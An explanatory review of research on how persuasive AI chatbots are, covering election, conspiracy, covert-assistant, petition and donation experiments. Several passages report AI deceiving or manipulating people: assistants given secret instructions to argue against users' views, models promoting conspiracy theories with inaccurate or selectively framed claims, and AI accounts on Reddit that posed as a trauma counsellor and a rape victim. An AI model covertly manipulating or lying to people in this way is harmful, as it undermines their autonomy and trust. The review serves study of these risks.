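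Researchers can partly account for prior beliefs by measuring them beforehand. When Stagnaro and colleagues did so, the advantage of a politically convenient answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This is some of the better evidence that motivation plays a part, but a short survey can't capture everything a person believes about taxes or the police, so prior beliefs may still explain some of the remaining 8.1 points.

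Presenting evidence to a large group is unlikely to make its views worse on average, although one might expect evidence to backfire if identity were driving people's reactions. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. But in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably caused backfire. Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in three large experiments designed to give it a good chance of appearing. Backfire probably still happens to some individuals.

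Coppock (2023), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, concludes from many survey experiments that people on both sides of an issue usually move in the direction of the evidence, and by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. If the voter goes from 20 to 23 and an opponent goes from 80 to 83 after reading the same article, they are still 60 points apart. A journalist who looked only at the gap could conclude that the article had persuaded nobody.

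The experiments with GPT-4 described earlier fit this only loosely, because everyone in them got arguments against their own view. Argyle and colleagues found that the relative effects of different message styles were much the same among people who started out conservative, liberal or neutral, although some groups were easier to persuade overall. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* tested replies to people's views on the issue that mattered most to them. Respectful, evidence-based replies made people more open to other views, but whether the reply came from a supporter of their own party made no significant difference. By contrast, Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* reports experiments by Robb Willer and colleagues in which messages in favour of policies had the most effect on people who already supported those policies.

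Parallel movement can be consistent with Johnson and Eagly's finding that people with their values at stake were harder to persuade. Coppock mostly compares people on opposite sides of an issue, who can be equally uninvolved in it. Many people on both sides of a typical policy question don't hold their view very strongly. The gun-control voter may move in the same direction as everyone else and still move less.

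Loyalty and trust can keep people divided even if they all respond reasonably to evidence. If the voter trusts only the club's newsletter and his sister trusts only a public broadcaster, they could both update fairly for years and end up disagreeing more. Motivated reasoning may still affect whom he decides to listen to, since it is hard to test whether he has good reasons to trust the newsletter or trusts it because his friends do. A change in one of his beliefs needn't affect his loyalty to his party, and people's feelings about the parties can also change separately from their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one group of partisans felt about 6 points warmer towards the other party after one of its members agreed with them, with no reliable change in how polarized their attitudes were.

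### Arguing with a machine

A chatbot doesn't belong to a voter's shooting club or, as far as most people can tell, to the party he dislikes. He can concede a point to it without anyone else knowing. So people might be less defensive with an AI than with a person, which would make an AI more effective at changing identity-related beliefs even if its arguments were no better.

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies that support this. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who argued against their view. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking with another person. People argued back less when they thought the partner was an AI, and the AI persuaded them more. Many of these participants believed that an AI has no real opinions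 or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

When to exercise is close to a low-involvement choice, though, and people rarely lose friends over it, so the result is probably a better guide to conversations about products than about guns. Someone who argues to change his opponent's mind may well give up when the opponent is a machine, but someone who argues to protect his own beliefs has as much reason to argue with a machine as with a person.

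Stanford reports four experiments on political topics by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Everyone read the same message against their own position, and the researchers told some of them that an AI had written it. Those people were more receptive to the opposing view, more willing to share it or look for more information, and less hostile towards the other side. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. As in the research on two-sided messages, these results mainly concern openness rather than attitude change.

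Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the same advantage for AI and found the opposite. They adapted a method from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which a chatbot responds to the reasons each believer gives. Participants discussed a Covid-19 conspiracy theory that they believed. Compared with a control group, their confidence in it fell by about 8 points when they knew they were talking with a chatbot and by about 14 when they thought it was a person. There was no clear difference in how much they argued back. They saw the chatbot as less neutral than the supposed human, which seemed to explain part of the difference in how far their confidence fell.

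Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have made the remaining group slightly more trusting, although the two groups had similar beliefs at the start. An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which used nearly the same method on conspiracy theories in general, found that the label made no difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI when their health is involved, or that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative. An AI speaker probably has no fixed advantage, and much probably depends on whether people consider it neutral.

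DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this directly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They had ChatGPT argue, in three short rounds, with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added true information about the politics of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

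Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, with the stronger warning. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 percent. A general warning that AI can be biased, with no mention of a party, had no measurable effect, so the stronger warning worked by suggesting that ChatGPT was on the other side.

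The researchers selected people who held a misconception, and everyone in the experiment talked with ChatGPT. Some participants would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. The comparison between groups is still sound, but the warning may have reduced the real persuasive effect by more than 28 percent. For example, if 0.2 points of the drop would have happened anyway, the warning reduced the true effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by about a third.

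People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, rather than simply dismissing what ChatGPT told them. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. But the warning had a similar effect on weak and strong partisans, and on people whose misconception went against their own party's position. A Republican who supports rent control isn't defending a party position, so the simplest version of identity protection doesn't explain why the warning affected him. He may just have thought that a biased source should be questioned harder. The tests within these smaller groups were less precise, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

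The eBook experiment had a roughly similar result for shopping. Labels and a warning about sponsored books reduced the chatbot's effect on choices by about 17 percent, a drop that could have been chance. The outcomes are too different to compare closely, and both figures are uncertain enough that the true reductions could be the same. So it isn't clear that a warning about political bias protects people any better than a warning about a sales pitch. In both cases, most of the chatbot's influence remained.

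## How far conversations with AI move political views

ChatGPT kept most of its influence on people who held economic misconceptions even after they were warned that it favoured the other party. Ordinary campaigning, against which that influence can be judged, has very little effect. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who also ran the deep-canvassing experiments, combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments with ads from the 2016 presidential campaign, in which an ad changed ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Participants watched the ads as part of a survey, so the effect was small even when getting people's attention was not a problem.

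Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Conversations with AI have had larger effects in nearly every experiment, though the sizes vary widely.

### Candidates in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI exchanged three rounds of messages with each person, stayed polite and chose facts to suit the person's stated priorities. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation.

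People who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris AI. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 points. Because the two AIs argued in opposite directions, one conversation moved the average person by about half the gap, roughly 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. The effect on voting intentions was also smaller in the United States than in Canada. The pro-Harris AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 3 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump AI, while the corresponding figure for Mark Carney in Canada was 8 points.

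Attitude strength is a plausible explanation. By 2024 Americans had been hearing about Trump as a politician for nine years, whereas Carney had led his party for less than two months when Canadians voted. The data fit this fairly well. Participants' earlier ratings, together with the AI they talked to, explained 94 percent of the variation in later ratings in the United States and about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. Some of that difference is because Americans were more divided to begin with, which makes their later ratings easier to predict. But the regressions also imply that later ratings were typically within about 11 points of the predicted ones in the United States and about 17 points in the other countries. American preferences therefore seem to have been firmer even over a few minutes, though this could be partly because many Americans started at 0 or 100 and could only move one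 way.

Differences in the conversations explain less. Some of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities and were less persuasive than those about policy, but even the policy conversations produced a gap of only about 4 points. In Canada, the choice among three language models made no clear difference. Still, the countries differ in many ways besides how strongly people feel about the candidates, and three elections are too few to separate the effects of those differences.

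Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which allows a comparison between people with strong and less extreme views on the same question. Compared with a control group, the AI raised support by 15 points among 99 strong opponents and lowered it by 6 points among 209 strong supporters. Among 193 people with less extreme views, support differed by 23 points between those who heard arguments for the measure and those who heard arguments against it, or about 11 points in each direction. If extreme attitudes were always hard to change, the strong opponents should have moved less than the people with less extreme views. There was no sign that they did, although the estimate for them is rough, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

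People can probably be firmly against legal psychedelics without knowing or caring much about them. The same conversations had no measurable effect on attitudes to legal cannabis, which Massachusetts voters had approved in 2016. Voters may have had more settled views on cannabis, and the AI may also have had little to say about it. Familiarity with the subject seems to predict resistance better than how extreme someone's answer is.

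### Facts, training and accuracy

When the researchers told the AI not to use facts, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also found that information matters a great deal. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for 9 minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale.

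The researchers tried eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Strategies based on deep canvassing and on moral arguments did worse than the plain instruction. Earlier research found that moral arguments worked better on people with moral convictions about an issue, but on most of the 707 issues, few people have such convictions.

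Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of improving the persuader:

- **Size.** A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
- **Training.** The researchers used 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, it picked the best of at least 12 drafts. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which had been 7.3. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive conversations added nothing measurable.
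- **Personalization.** Giving the model information about the person added 0.4 points.

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 increased its persuasive effect by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The personalization result agrees with the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, but the conversation result doesn't. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, an advantage of 2.9 points. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, though they could probably have detected one of that size. One possible reason is that people have already heard most of the arguments about immigration, so a longer exchange adds less than it would on an obscure issue.

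More persuasion usually came with less accuracy. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

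The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive methods would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. Someone who starts at 20 has more room to move than someone who starts at 85, so the larger figure for opponents doesn't mean that their beliefs were easier to change. Many opponents may also have had no real opinion and happened to answer below 50.

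### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain had a text conversation about one of ten policies without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

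| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points, compared with a non-political chat) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Of the people who initially disagreed, 48 percent switched to the AI's side, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. Some would have switched anyway, but that doesn't explain the difference between the AI and the humans.

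The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it writes. An ordinary AI reply was 294 words long and began almost immediately, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

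It is unclear whether participants weighed all those claims. In the elaboration likelihood model, a large number of arguments can persuade people even if they don't evaluate each one. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. This suggests that they weren't checking the claims closely.

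Under the model, if the AI had relied mainly on cues, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. It didn't, although most of both effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The debaters had voted to use the policies they expected to argue most persuasively. That was a fair way to help the human side, but it probably favoured issues on which people were willing to change their minds. The experiments are strong evidence that AI beats experts at this task, but weaker evidence about how either would do on a subject people had argued about for years.

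### Conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organization Forethought, gives the reduction as 20 percent, still present two months later. This challenges a common view in psychology that people hold such beliefs because at some level they want to, which would make these beliefs a harder case and facts almost useless against them.

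AI can persuade people even when it is wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. About 4,000 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. In the first of four studies, participants' average belief started at 55 out of 100. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 14 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects.

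Telling GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut the average rise in belief to about 5 points when it argued for a theory, and left the fall almost unchanged when it argued against one. Sometimes the model started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to support. In other conversations it misled people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points.

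The two directions differed in ways the average effects don't show. In the first study, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people believed the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. So the AI had changed people's answers a lot without creating an attitude strong enough to resist an immediate correction from another AI.

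Because everyone in these studies started out unsure, the comparison between the two directions is fair, but the results can't show whether an AI could persuade someone who was confident that a theory was false. The 2024 experiment is better evidence on committed people because its participants already believed the theories. However, someone who believes that the moon landing was faked may not have any friends who would mind if they stopped believing it.

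The fourth study measured what people were willing to say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for a theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, and the rise could have been due to chance. Participants were apparently willing to move towards a theory privately but cautious about telling others. If people mostly protect their reputation among friends, as in the shooting club example, we would expect public statements to be harder to change than private beliefs when the new view is disreputable.

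### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in all of these experiments were paid to discuss the topic with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the main experiment to become familiar with it.

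The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The others used the ordinary assistant, and at the end 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

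The secret instruction let the assistant mention universal basic income (UBI) only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. It set these limits because an assistant that kept bringing up the same policy would look suspicious. Someone who asked whether robots would replace warehouse workers might get a normal answer that ended with a reason to support or oppose UBI.

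Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) partly because they thought people's views on it would be easy to change. Few Americans have thought about it much, politicians on both the left and the right have endorsed similar ideas, and everyday questions about money are openings to mention it.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
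| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in votes if $1,500 a month were on the ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion had about as large an effect as a campaign ad, with a margin of error that included zero. The open conversation had ten times the effect in the same population and on the same issue, so UBI being an unusually hard subject can't explain the difference.

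One reason was lack of exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered UBI, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They then added suggested questions about the economy and an economic news story to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw the assistant mention UBI.

But exposure explains only part of the difference. The assistant argued its assigned side at least once with about half of the group. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged 0.068 standard deviations among them, still less than a fifth of 0.36.

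Timing explains some of the rest, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This group wasn't randomly chosen, though. The remaining difference probably comes from the amount of argument. The sentences about UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the open one.

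Secrecy itself doesn't seem to have prevented persuasion. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. Defending it shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and no effect was measurable after nine.

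A company could make the covert argument stronger, but users might leave. Even this mild version made people slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could also train its model to persuade, which the researchers didn't try.

The experiment provides little evidence about entrenched beliefs. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue. They found no sign that the covert effect depended on how extreme people's views of UBI were, and only unreliable evidence that the open conversation had less effect on more extreme views. But as with psychedelics, someone can strongly oppose UBI the first time they hear of it, so an extreme view isn't necessarily an entrenched one. The gun-control voter has had twenty years to learn the arguments, and nobody in this experiment was in his position on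 UBI.

Testing such beliefs the same way would be difficult because people rarely raise the subject. Only 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform were about abortion. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would bring it up about once every five years.

### Who brings up the subject

These figures suggest a difference between shoppers and voters that doesn't depend on how strongly they feel. A shopper who asks a chatbot for a detective novel has raised the subject, wants a recommendation and will choose within minutes. The eBook chatbots could therefore promote a sponsored title in every conversation without seeming out of place. A chatbot meant to change someone's view of gun laws usually has to wait for the subject to come up or introduce it.

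The closest political equivalent of the shopper is someone who asks a chatbot how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. Around 0.5 percent of American conversations with its model Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about one of every 10,000 conversations.

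This could still be many people, since a hundred million conversations would include 10,000 requests for a recommendation. Many of those users might be undecided about a local judge or bond measure, and a chatbot might redirect their votes about as easily as it redirects a choice of novel. But Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics tend to be the most politically engaged, and their attitudes are usually the hardest to change. Both could be true, since asking for advice on an unfamiliar local race is different from wanting to argue about immigration.

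Political persuasion also has to last longer. An argument for an eBook only has to work until the shopper buys it, whereas a voter persuaded in June must still be persuaded in November and may hear from the other side in between. In the experiments on British policies, about two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

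### From the laboratory to an election

Tadepalli argues that experiments test persuasion in its easiest form, because participants have already agreed to listen. Tadepalli's examples include a campaign that used AI to text voters before the 2026 midterms. Only 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which comes to about 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters contacted. If each had worked as well as the open conversation about UBI, the campaign would have gained 4 to 7 votes per 10,000. That assumption is generous for an election, though shorter exchanges might have added some votes.

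Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Republican groups accounted for about 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated ads, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. But we would expect AI-generated ads, like other ads, to have tiny effects, and polling errors could easily hide a one-point shift, so we can learn little from the result about how persuasive AI is in conversation. Covert influence campaigns are a somewhat better test, since they could use AI as aggressively as they liked. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns covered five, none of which reached a real audience to any meaningful extent.

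Cost estimates also suggest a modest advantage for AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the experiments might suggest, because most of the money is spent on starting conversations, and a more persuasive AI doesn't reduce that cost.

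Linch judges current AI to be somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and getting attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. The UBI experiment partly supports this judgement. Covert arguments barely affected one randomly chosen group in ordinary use, while another group from the same pool of participants was quite persuadable in an open conversation. Effects outside the laboratory seem to be lacking mostly because such conversations are, so current effects could be a poor guide to a future in which people discuss politics with AI much more often.

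In at least one case, AI appears to have changed minds outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 percent of human users did. The accounts lied freely, for example by claiming to be a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. But people go to that forum to post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI didn't have to get their attention or raise the subject, and they had already said they were willing to change their minds.

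## Changing beliefs and prompting actions

The Reddit users who were persuaded by an AI account only had to say so in a comment. A persuader who wants a vote or a donation needs people to do more, and a change of opinion leads to action less reliably than one might expect. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, conversations that strengthened people's belief in a theory had little effect on what they would post about it. People also sometimes act before they form an opinion, as when a shopper buys a brand she has no opinion of.

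### Why attitudes predict behaviour imperfectly

Some of the gap between attitudes and actions arises because researchers ask about attitudes that are too general. *Searching for New Human Behavior Model in Explaining Energy Transition* reports that Fishbein and Ajzen found a correlation of only 0.17 between people's attitude to religion and their intentions to perform each of 100 religious acts. A devout person who sings badly, for example, may well not join the choir. Ajzen therefore recommended measuring attitude and behavior for the same action, place and time. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* notes that individual studies which do this find stronger links. A person's attitude to signing a particular petition today should predict whether she signs it much better than her attitude to animal welfare does.

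*The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis covering more than 28,000 people, found a correlation of 0.54 between attitudes to eating something and the intention to eat it, and of 0.45 between that intention and actually eating it. The second correlation means that even specific intentions account for only about 20 percent of the variation in what people do.

Opportunity explains part of the rest. Someone may intend to eat fish but find that the shop has none, or agree with a petition that never reaches her. People also differ in whether they think they can do something. In *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, this belief was among the better predictors of behaviour, along with intentions and how people felt about the activity.

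The difficulty of an act also matters, though perhaps in a simpler way than many researchers assumed. Several theories predict that the influence of attitudes on an act depends on how demanding it is. Kaiser and Schultz tested three of these theories on environmental behaviour with 3,338 people, and *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* reports that they found no support for any of them. The correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.54 regardless of difficulty. So when an act gets harder, fewer people do it, but those who still do are keener. The finding applies only to acts that between 5 and 95 percent of people perform.

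A habit is a learned link between a cue and an impulse to act, which *Energy-Saving Behaviours in Workplaces* distinguishes from merely having done something often. The detergent shopper may reach for the familiar box when she sees it, even after a friend has convinced her that another brand cleans better. *Towards parsimony in habit measurement* found correlations of at least 0.42 between measures of habit and behaviour in four datasets, about as strong as the link between intentions and eating.

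### Opponents and supporters

A persuader can get more people to act by winning over opponents or by mobilization, which means getting people who already agree to act. In an election, converting an opponent who was going to vote anyway changes the margin by two, because the other side loses a vote and the persuader's side gains one. Getting a supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one. Mobilization is still the better use of time if supporters are more than twice as easy to get to vote as opponents are to convert. They often will be, because they don't need to change their minds first.

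A petition counts only the people who sign, so a converted opponent adds one signature, the same as an existing supporter. But the opponent must first be persuaded to support the cause, and then go through the same steps to sign.

### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people through those steps. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. Most participants discussed one petition with a leading language model told to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth talked with a model about something non-political, such as recycling. The average conversation lasted seven minutes.

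Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. Only people who finished counted as having signed. This is a much better measure than asking people whether they would sign, although the worst consequence for most signers was probably some unwanted email.

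The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organization, and when they could redirect money to another charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it where it was. The effect was least reliable for the most tedious act, which was clicking the screen up to 100 times to raise 3 pence a click for the organization. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer reliable without the petition on child poverty.

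It's hard to say why the second experiment had a larger effect. It used strategies designed to prompt action, but also newer models and two different petitions. Both experiments included a strategy that told the model to give people information about the issue, which raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. Much of the difference between the experiments therefore seems to have come from something other than the new strategies.

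The comparison group never discussed the petition, so the measured effect includes the influence of spending seven minutes on a cause and being urged to sign. A human canvasser might produce much of the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions, including some with canvassers and direct messages, and found that many had smaller effects than theirs. Those studies differed a lot from one another, however, and none of this evidence directly compares AI with people.

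### Facts changed attitudes but didn't add signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how much conversations changed attitudes and how much they increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations concern methods of persuasion, not individual people. Knowing which method changed attitudes most didn't help to predict which one got the most signatures. People who loved a petition may still have been more likely to sign it than people who hated it.

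The two correlations are also imprecise, because the first is based on only fifteen conditions and the second on eight. By the usual formula, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the second with anything from −0.60 to 0.79. The first experiment had around 430 people in each condition, so each signing rate is uncertain by about 2 points, and small real differences between methods could easily go undetected. Based on these two correlations alone, a moderately strong link between changing attitudes and getting signatures is still quite possible.

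The results for information are more convincing because they come from a direct comparison. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts. The effects on signing were similar (12 points for information and 13 for the mixture). In the second experiment, information was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

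| Strategy in the second experiment | What the model did | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Concrete plans | Helped people settle when, where and how they would act | 21.2 |
| Step-by-step commitment | Led people from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

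The other four strategies fell between the last two rows. They were emotional appeals, telling people they were the sort who act on their values, getting them to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what one person's action achieves.

The amount people said they had learned was also closely related to effects on attitudes but not to effects on signing. Across conditions, the correlations were 0.87 and −0.15 respectively in the first experiment, and nearly identical in the second. The strong correlation with attitudes shows that there were enough conditions to detect a very strong relationship. But people's reports of learning may partly result from persuasion, since people who have just changed their minds probably like to think they learned something.

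Mobilization is a good explanation for this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't strongly supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who had. A woman who already thinks farmers shouldn't keep sows in cages will hardly change her view when she hears more facts about cages. But she may never have acted on that view, and a conversation that ends with a link and a plan gives her an occasion to do so. A man who thinks the subject is overblown might learn a lot from the same facts and move from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale, which is a bigger change than hers, but he still won't sign.

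The researchers checked whether a ceiling on the ratings could explain the difference and concluded that it didn't. But the analysis was exploratory, and they counted only people who rated their agreement above 5 out of 7 as supporters, so the other group included people who were mildly in favour as well as real opponents. The experiments are decent evidence that AI can get sympathetic people to act, but much weaker evidence on whether it can get opponents of a cause to sign for it.

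The eight strategies also differed surprisingly little. Their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 points. Perhaps most of the effect came from the several minutes of attention to the cause and the push to sign that they all shared.

### Pennies for Save the Children

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, added a donation experiment to their contest between AI and debaters. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or the AI, or chatted about something unrelated, then decided how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity.

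Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The AI increased the share of people who gave by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more. The model had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. That is information too, but about the act of donating rather than the issue, which might be why it worked here.

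Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because the canvassers were only trying to get fractions of a pound, and success at that may not carry over to real donations. AppcoUK's record supports the objection. The firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, more than 36 times the most anyone could give in the experiment. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation that brought in an extra 7 pence cost about £23.

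Participants were also giving away a small windfall they had just earned, which is different from signing up for a monthly payment. Canvassers may be best at getting people to agree to monthly payments, because they ask in person and the listener has already stopped to talk. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers, but it is unknown how large that advantage would be when donors have to think about their household budget.

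### Small requests that lead to larger ones

If AI is good at prompting actions that take little effort, it might use them to lead people to more demanding ones. Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested this idea, later known as the foot-in-the-door technique, in *Compliance without Pressure*. In their first experiment, a caller asked Californian housewives a few questions about household soap. Days later, the same caller asked whether a team of five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards. About 53 percent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who had received no earlier call.

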